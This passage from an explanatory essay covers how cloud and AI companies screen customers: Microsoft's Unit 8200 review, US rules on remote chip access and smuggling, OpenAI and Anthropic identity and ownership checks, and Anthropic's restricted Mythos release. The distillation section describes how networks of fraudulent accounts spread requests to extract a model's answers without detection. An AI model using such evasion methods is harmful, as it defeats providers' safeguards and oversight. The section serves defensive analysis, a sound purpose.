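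The affair also showed that a cloud customer can lose much more than the buyer of a machine. A company that owned its mail server would have kept its old messages whatever the server's maker decided.

### WikiLeaks and Parler

Providers that drop a customer because of the customer's conduct usually rely on their own terms of service, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the customer broke those terms.

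In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. When attackers flooded its website with traffic, it moved the site to servers rented from Amazon. Amazon removed the site on 1 December, after staff of Joseph Lieberman, chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted the company. Amazon denied that a government inquiry had caused the decision. It said WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and could not plausibly have checked so many for the names of people whom publication might endanger.

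The danger to people named in the cables was a serious concern, though WikiLeaks had released only a small part of the collection by then. The argument about rights was weak, because American copyright law does not protect the government's own documents and newspapers were printing the same cables. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. The site soon moved to European hosts, so Amazon's decision did little to keep the cables from the public. WikiLeaks had more trouble replacing PayPal, Visa and MasterCard, which stopped handling its donations that month.

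Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran on Amazon's servers and found it harder to replace Amazon. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night. Amazon said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material. It offered to preserve Parler's data and help with the move to another host.

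Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Amazon pointed to another clause, which let it suspend a customer immediately. On 21 January a federal judge found that Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim and refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it reopened with a smaller provider.

Amazon had a better case against Parler than against WikiLeaks because it had complained about specific Parler posts beforehand. It could easily see what both customers were doing because they ran public websites.

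### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft knew much less about Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency and a customer of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. During the war in Gaza, employees and the press accused Microsoft of helping the army to harm civilians. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people or broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines or in other companies' clouds.

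On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Its sources said the system captured millions of calls a day. According to leaked documents cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

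Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for Israel's defence ministry. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including protection against cyberattacks.

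The review used only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, which showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft did not open the stored files, because it promises customers that it will not read their content in this kind of investigation. It could therefore tell how much the ministry was storing, but not whether the files were phone calls or satellite pictures. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promise.

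This data was on Microsoft's own servers, so the limits Microsoft described in May do not explain why its earlier review missed the problem. Microsoft already had billing records during that review, but it had no specific accusation to check them against. Its local staff may also have told headquarters too little. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the office's work with the ministry. According to The Decoder's account of the Globes reporting, one question was whether the office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry was using Microsoft's systems.

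In its final report in 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter reviews before contracts with national security customers and new checks when circumstances change. It will also examine how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States, presumably because an employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell a manager abroad. Employees can now report concerns about a customer anonymously. That may be the most useful change, since the Guardian relied heavily on insiders for its story, and at Polaroid it was also an employee, a chemist, who noticed the passbook photographs.

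Unit 8200 seems to have kept its recordings. The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the August article, and intelligence sources said that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to a request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft's own report mentions the apparent plan to use a competitor. Microsoft stopped supplying the system, which probably caused the unit some expense and delay, but there is no good evidence that this ended the surveillance.

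Amazon might not have been free to do what Microsoft did. Amazon and Google supply the Israeli government under a separate contract called Nimbus. According to leaked documents described in The Wire's *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, the contract forbids both companies from cutting Israel off, even if their policies change. Israeli officials had worried that employees, shareholders or foreign lawsuits might push the companies to withdraw. Any large customer with the same worry could ask for such a clause, and a provider that agrees to one gives up its main advantage over a seller of machines, which is the ability to cut that customer off later.

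### Whether providers should judge their customers

Some critics object to companies having the power to refuse customers at all. The EFF criticised Amazon's 2010 decision to drop WikiLeaks as a threat to free speech online. In 2017 Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, removed a neo-Nazi site and then told employees that nobody should have the power he had just used. An infrastructure company answers to its owners, may give in to pressure from a senator or the press, and can silence a customer without a trial. Lawfare makes a similar point about Unit 8200, arguing that private "kill switches" give technology companies new power over state surveillance and new responsibilities.

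Others reply that a company also makes a decision when it knows of abuse and keeps supplying the service. Smith partly accepted this when he told employees that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. The EFF now urges Google and Amazon to suspend services to Israel where there is a credible risk of serious harm, even without definitive proof of misuse. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), published with a letter from several rights groups, pressed Microsoft to go beyond its partial suspension.

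However, "credible risk" could also have justified removing WikiLeaks, since the cables named people whom publication might endanger. The EFF could answer that removing a publisher takes information away from the public, whereas a spy agency has power over people who never agreed to its surveillance and usually cannot challenge it in court. That is a good answer, and it suggests that providers should need stronger evidence before they drop a customer for speech. But a private company would still have to decide which kind of customer it is dealing with, often under pressure from whoever complains loudest.

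A company can at least make these decisions easier to check by warning the customer, giving its reasons and listening to a reply. The companies varied widely in this:

| Refusal | Warning | Reasons | Chance to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | None publicly known | Public statement the next day | None publicly known |
| Slack, 2018 | None, users complained | Sanctions law | Review on request |
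| GitHub, 2019 | None, which GitHub blamed on the law | Sanctions law | Appeal form |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | About a day, after weeks of complaints | Letter describing violent posts | Lawsuit, in which Parler failed to get the service restored |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | None, according to Nayara | EU sanctions, according to Nayara | Lawsuit, and service restored within days |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Private notice about a week before the public announcement | Breach of the terms of service | Ministry could submit evidence |

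Warning a customer before cutting it off gives a guilty one time to copy its data and leave. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement. For most customers, this risk matters less than the harm of being cut off by mistake without warning, and a provider that only wants to stop helping a customer doesn't need to keep it from taking its data.

The public often learns less about a suspension than the customer does. In 2026 the EFF complained that Microsoft had still not disclosed its full findings or exactly which services it had suspended. Without those details, the public can't judge whether Microsoft cut off too much or too little.

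The most powerful customers were best able to make their case. Microsoft discussed its decision with a defence ministry, and Nayara could afford to go to court, while the student in Canada had to complain on Twitter. Sanctions law does little to correct this, because OFAC fines companies for serving customers barred by sanctions, but no agency fines them for refusing customers they could lawfully serve. When the only evidence against a user is an old login, a company could ask for proof of residence before closing the account. GitHub's appeal form did roughly this, but after the account had been closed.

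## Rules on who may rent advanced computing power

In 1993 DEC let outsiders try its new machines by logging in remotely. Although DEC shipped them no computers, its staff worried that the trial might break export rules, and the company ended it. Officials had written those rules mainly for shipments, but a foreigner using a machine over a network could do much the same work as one who owned it.

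Later in the 1990s, American officials dealt with remote users by placing conditions on computer exports. A foreign buyer of a supercomputer might have to follow a *safeguard plan*, which required it to control who used the machine, including people who logged in from other sites. The government could demand this because it had licensed the export. The government had much less power over a company that kept its computer and rented it out by the hour.

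BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer who rents a computer receives the results of its calculations, while the hardware stays where it is. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced AI chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

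Weapons work was an exception. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, though a customer with such plans would be unlikely to disclose them.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The first American attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, using them for an attack and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring companies that rent out servers and storage to verify the identity of every foreign customer.

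In October 2023, Egan and Heim argued for applying the idea to AI. They said that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes an enormous amount of computing power, and that fairly few companies can rent out that much. Those companies could identify the customers who used the most and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim also thought this would be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off later. They wanted a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and for the government to adjust it as technology changed.

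President Biden's order on AI, issued at the end of that month, told the Commerce Department to require reports on large training runs by foreign customers. In January 2024 the department combined the two orders in one proposed rule. A cloud company would have to collect each foreign customer's:

- name and address, and for a firm, the country whose law it was organised under;
- *beneficial owners*, meaning the people who held at least 25 percent of a firm or had substantial control over it;
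- means and source of payment;
- email address and telephone number;
- internet addresses, with the times at which the customer used them to reach the account.

The company could choose its own verification methods, but it would have to describe them to the department and certify every year that it was following them. It would also have to report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order had provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10²⁶ calculations. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips would take about ten months to do that many.

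Foreign resellers would need their own procedures for checking customers' identities. The American cloud company would have to make sure its resellers had these procedures, give the Commerce Department a copy on request, and drop any reseller that did not comply. In 1985, the department made DEC and other computer exporters supervise their distributors in much the same way.

Cloud companies objected that they could not tell which customers were foreign without checking everyone, including Americans. They feared that customers who disliked the checks would move to foreign competitors, and pointed out that a criminal could pass the checks with a stolen identity. They also said that they could not see what customers were computing and had promised not to look.

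These objections are strong for the hackers targeted by the 2021 order, who may need one cheap server for a week and can rent it under somebody else's name. They are weaker for AI training, because a company that rents out 10,000 chips for ten months charges a lot of money and probably negotiates the contract in person, so it can afford to find out who the customer is. It still cannot be sure that the customer is training a model, but few other jobs need that many chips for so long.

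The Commerce Department appears never to have made the proposal final. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the mandate for reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order stayed in place, but without a final rule it places no duty on cloud companies. They still check names against sanctions lists, but that takes much less work than finding out who owns a firm.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

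In January 2025, five days before leaving office, the Biden administration also published a much broader control on the chips themselves, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Eighteen close allies and partners would have had easy access. Most other countries would have been limited to about 50,000 H200s each over three years, with ways for approved companies to exceed the limit. Countries under an American arms embargo could have expected refusal.

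The rule also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer would have needed a licence to send weights under this classification to many countries. It applied only to closed models, whose makers keep the weights private.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. It did not remove the text until November 2026, so for eighteen months companies had to guess which parts still applied. BIS deleted most of the rule, including 4E091, so export law no longer has a specific entry for model weights.

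### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Without a working replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, the main controls on AI chips depended on the buyer's country and ownership. Sellers could learn little from these about who would use the chips. For example, Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

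This was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. But Megaspeed had close ties to China, as *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the company's directors were in China. Nvidia nevertheless made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, a public mark of approval.

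US officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China itself. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, though it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

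There is evidence of smuggling beyond Megaspeed. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In that case, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of power, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, another early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Chinese financial filings also suggest that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor shop. Moonshot disputes the filings.

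Grunewald observes that in most of these cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for, and still received them. The mismatch is the same as in BIS's example of the bakery that orders lasers, but on a much larger scale. A seller could have asked OBON for its data centre's address and electricity contract, since a buyer cannot easily fake a 100-megawatt power supply.

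Estimates of the total are less certain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Part of its evidence is that China reports server imports from Taiwan 75 times as large as the exports to China that Taiwan reports. Much of this gap has legitimate causes. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Prices are better evidence, because servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

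Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI. By comparison, only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since December 2025, when the United States began to allow those sales. If these estimates are even roughly right, the controls on direct sales missed a large part of the computing power that Chinese companies used.

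The US government was slow to act on chip rentals. In August 2026 it was still studying how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). A scandal prompted faster action in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. His resignation heightened concern that China could rent advanced chips through Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. By early December Huang was back at Nvidia and the rules had changed.

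### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS announced the new rule on 16 November, about a week after the resignation, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule instead of BIS, as the bureau itself pointed out (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

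The government regulates the chips in the data centre, as it did with supercomputers in the 1990s. The rule does not make renting a computer an export, and Wiley notes that BIS's old position partly survives. An exporter of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies based, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate *total processing performance* (TPP).

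TPP is a successor to the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s. To calculate it, an engineer multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do in a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre therefore reaches the threshold when it provides Chinese companies with about 758 H200s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are rated at about 36,000 TPP each. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were far above this level.

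The threshold is also much stricter than the one in the 2024 cloud proposal, which would have required a cloud company to report a customer's training run only if it was on course to reach 10²⁶ calculations. A customer with 758 H200s, running at 40 percent of their rated speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, would need more than ten years to do that many. The new rule can require a licence before that customer does any calculations.

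An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting chips between *linked data centres*, because the rule counts them together. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H200s to Chinese companies count as 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several operators whose sites are not linked. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running a finished model, because each site can serve different users.

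### What the exporter and the data centre have to find out

The rule uses the knowledge standard, but an exporter cannot rely only on what the data centre tells it, because the exporter and the data centre must each check who owns or controls their customers. Checking for control as well as ownership could matter a great deal with a firm like Megaspeed, whose largest customer was reportedly also its lender.

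A data centre that changes how it uses its chips after delivery may need a licence. Suppose one in Japan buys 2,000 H200s for local hospitals and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The exporter did nothing wrong, but the data centre now needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Export law often ignores a small share of American components in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that this allowance does not apply here.

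BIS gave data centres that were already serving such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year or two, but less so to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

The government will consider applications case by case. It exempted *commercial recommender systems*, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not regard them as the same kind of security threat. The exemption is difficult for data centres to apply, because a social media company may also train language models, and can do so on the same chips that rank its videos. The operator would need some evidence of what its customer was running, but cloud companies have always said they cannot see this.

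For five countries with a high risk of diversion, the rule depends much less on what the seller knows. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Stan reports that companies using this exemption must file monthly reports. The licence requirement means officials will see an order from a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave, and can compare it with intelligence the seller does not have. This is probably the most useful part of the rule, because in most of the smuggling cases the sellers had asked too little or believed what buyers told them.

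Smugglers can move to a sixth country, but the Commerce Department can add countries to the list. It has also threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

The rule covers only data centres abroad, which leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. The 2024 proposal would at least have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers on American soil. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further and let BIS control remote access.

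### Firms that Chinese companies partly own

The headquarters test misses some firms owned by companies on the Entity List. Suppose two Chinese companies on the list each own 30 percent of a Singaporean cloud firm, and local investors own the rest. Neither Chinese company is clearly the parent, so the November rule may not treat the firm as Chinese. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, however, the firm would face the same restrictions as the two companies, because together they own at least half of it.

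But BIS suspended that rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, and BIS said it would consider public comments on the rule later. Exporters thus had to prepare for the possible return of strict liability on ownership in two months, just as the new chip rule required them to investigate ownership under a knowledge standard.

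The Affiliates Rule applies only to firms that listed companies own, but it covers every product that the owner's listing covers, which may include ordinary goods such as screwdrivers. The November rule applies to every company with a Chinese parent, listed or not, but only for advanced chips. A seller of AI chips needs to know who owns a customer to comply with either rule, and could ask once for both. AI companies face a similar question when Chinese groups buy their services through foreign subsidiaries.

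### Industry's objections and the first effects

Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers shortly before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company told overseas cloud partners in early November 2026 that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign providers complained this would "definitely hurt business". The limit was still generous, because a provider with $1 billion in sales could earn $490 million from Chinese customers, enough to pay for many times 758 chips.

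The legal objection to the government's rule concerns earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about them "contestable". BIS had said twice that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, so a company that signed a five-year lease with a Chinese tenant on that basis has a fair complaint if officials now treat the lease as suspect. Morrison Foerster also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. The rule already applies, but companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

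John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

The first effects went well beyond Chinese tenants. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver machines already on order. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that banks have paused loans for related projects and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Even a Malaysian bank that wanted servers for its own use may have to wait until the licences are granted.

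Renting and smuggling chips were already getting harder for Chinese companies before the rule. Downing reported that the black-market price of a server rack with Nvidia B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. Growing demand may explain some of the increase, but buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could easily get the same chips another way.

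## How AI companies have screened their own customers

A company that sells access to an AI model can see more of what its customers do than one that rents out chips, because every request and answer passes through its system. Even so, OpenAI started checking the identity of the organisations it served only in 2025, five years after it first opened a commercial model to developers.

### From application reviews to identity checks

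OpenAI had begun with a stricter system. In 2020, developers who wanted to use its language model GPT-3 had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed each application to see what they meant to build. Computer makers had always found end use hard to establish, and OpenAI's reviewers had little to go on except the developer's own description. A small team can read applications from a few thousand developers, but not from a mass market. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list and let developers in supported countries sign up directly.

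After that, the main test for a new customer was location, which is easy to check automatically but also easy to evade. Blocking customers by location also does little good if they have an alternative. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers "shrugged", according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), and turned to models they could download and run themselves. At the time, Meta, another American company, made most of these models.

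In April 2025 OpenAI announced a check on organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that someone at the organisation would have to show a government-issued ID, and that the aim was to reduce unsafe use. The check also applied to customers in OpenAI's highest spending tier, some of whom complained on its user forum, in the thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, that they could not use the new o3 model without passing it.

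OpenAI now has two kinds of check, which it describes in *API Organization Verification*. Some products require one and some require both.

- *Business verification.* The customer gives its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and sometimes its intended use. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and screen the business for risk.
- *Identity verification.* A person photographs a physical passport, driving licence or similar card from a supported country, and may have to take a selfie to match it. A user's post, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, names an outside firm, Persona, as the one running this check.

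Customers that pass the screening can gain access to particular models or features, although some of these also need separate approval. Customers that fail keep the access they already had, so a mistake does much less harm than when Slack closed people's accounts.

An ID check establishes who opened an account, but not who employs that person or what they will do with the model, so an engineer at a front company can pass with a genuine passport. The check is more useful against a buyer who wants thousands of accounts. OpenAI lets each person verify only one, so the buyer would have to find thousands of people willing to verify with their own faces and documents. The check doesn't protect models that customers can use without verifying.

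Honest customers fail these checks too. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer had photographed an ID card on a screen instead of the card itself. Another customer verified a personal account and then could not reuse the ID for a business account older than ChatGPT. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a third complained that the checker had accepted the ID as real but OpenAI had still refused access, without a reason or a second try. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result and that it cannot give more details about a decision. Some applicants can retry or appeal, and OpenAI tells them so in the refusal notice.

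### Customers with Chinese owners

A Chinese company could get around a location rule by opening a subsidiary somewhere else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to stop this on 4 September 2025. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it barred any organisation whose ownership allows it to be controlled from a place where Claude is not available, such as China. This includes any firm more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

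Anthropic would not serve a software firm in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese retailer, even if the firm's staff and customers were Singaporean. Its policy applies whether or not the retailer is on a government list, so it covers far more firms than the government's suspended Affiliates Rule.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It also said these companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American firms. That last reason is partly commercial, but the policy also cost Anthropic business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars and called the policy the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company.

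OpenAI and Google did not follow. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that both were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies. The Pentagon had put all three parent companies on its "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

Both companies confirmed the sales, which were legal. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains that the 1260H list restricts what the Defense Department itself can buy, and that export law did not stop subsidiaries of listed firms from buying AI services. A parent company's listing is weak evidence of what an office in Singapore was doing with a model. But it was a public warning about the parent, and neither OpenAI nor Google could claim not to have known who the customers were.

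The two companies defended the sales differently. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned firms in places where it believes it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Google said its AI tools were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms of use that forbid customers to train rival models on the tools' output. It conceded that a determined user could get around a geographical limit.

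One advantage of OpenAI's policy is that a Chinese company that signs up under its own name is easier to watch than one that has to hide. In June, OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba after it suspected them of copying its models. It reported them to the US government but told the public only after the Financial Times got in touch, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. By then the users already had any answers they had collected. Google's terms, by themselves, are a promise from the customer, like the end-use statements that computer resellers signed in the 1990s.

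Anthropic's policy is the strictest, but to enforce it Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer, and a customer that expects to be refused will not volunteer that information. Anthropic admitted that the ban was hard to enforce, according to InternetUA's (2026) summary of the Financial Times report, and had begun closing routes around it only the week before.

The Atlantic Council compares these subsidiaries with the companies that spyware makers set up in new countries whenever one government tightens its rules. It recommends requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose their owners, and tracking the people who run restricted firms as well as the firms' names. The second recommendation resembles the Commerce Department's red flag about shared managers.

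### Distillation and the 25,000 accounts

The copying that OpenAI suspected is called *distillation*, which means training one AI model on another's answers. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard practice begins. For screening, the relevant line is the seller's terms of service, which forbid competitors from distilling its models.

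Distillation, in which a customer uses one model's answers to train a rival model, is hard to screen for because each request may be harmless on its own. A customer who asks Claude to fix a program may want a working program or a training example, and the request looks the same either way. Suspending the account stops further copying, but the provider cannot take back the answers it has already given.

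In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

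The arithmetic shows why checking accounts one at a time would not have caught this:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer can easily send Claude 26 requests in a day. Some of the accounts were probably much busier than average, but an operator with this many accounts can spread its requests so that no account stands out.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese labs in the February cases bought access from resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. The resellers mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. They acted as intermediaries, like the distributor that bought filters for Syria, but they could create a new false customer in minutes.

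Anthropic noticed the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. The accounts were coordinating to send large volumes of similar requests, focused on a few valuable skills such as programming. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which suggests that this kind of monitoring can work early enough to be useful. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

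These are Anthropic's accusations, and the company has an interest in making them, since it supports tighter export controls and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users in the same month, which gives the accusations some support. But the number of exchanges shows how hard somebody tried to copy Claude, and is only weak evidence of how much the copy improved. Confirming Anthropic's broader claim, that Chinese labs owe their rapid progress in significant part to American models, would require evidence from inside those labs.

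If the accusation against Alibaba is right, neither policy on Chinese-owned customers prevented distillation. Anthropic had banned Alibaba and OpenAI had accepted some of its subsidiaries, and both closed accounts only afterward.

Anthropic responded to the February cases by tightening verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because operators had most often used those routes to set up false accounts. The added checks therefore fell partly on small and independent users. Anthropic also shares signs of distillation with other AI companies, so that a banned lab cannot simply move to a competitor, and it has asked the government to clarify how much sharing antitrust law allows. Two senators planned an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly use the output of American models. The Commerce Department, which was trying to avoid more tension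 with Beijing, had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist.

### The first release of Mythos

Distillation makes AI companies worry about who collects their models' answers, but even a single answer can be dangerous if it helps someone hack. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

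Anthropic used an allowlist. It gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations, for a total of roughly 200.

To choose the second group, Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access. This screening was unusual because Anthropic considered how much harm others would suffer if an organisation went without the product, as well as what harm the organisation might do with it, which is what an export official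 asks.

The argument for favouring defenders was that if the people who maintain important software could use Mythos first, they could repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. Refusing everyone would have denied defenders that extra time. A repair to a browser also protects everyone who installs it, including people Anthropic would never have approved as customers.

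By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A flaw remains dangerous until someone has confirmed it, written a fix and persuaded users to install it, so that figure overstates the gain in safety. Anthropic acknowledged that these steps had replaced the search for flaws as the bottleneck.

### Access tiers for security work

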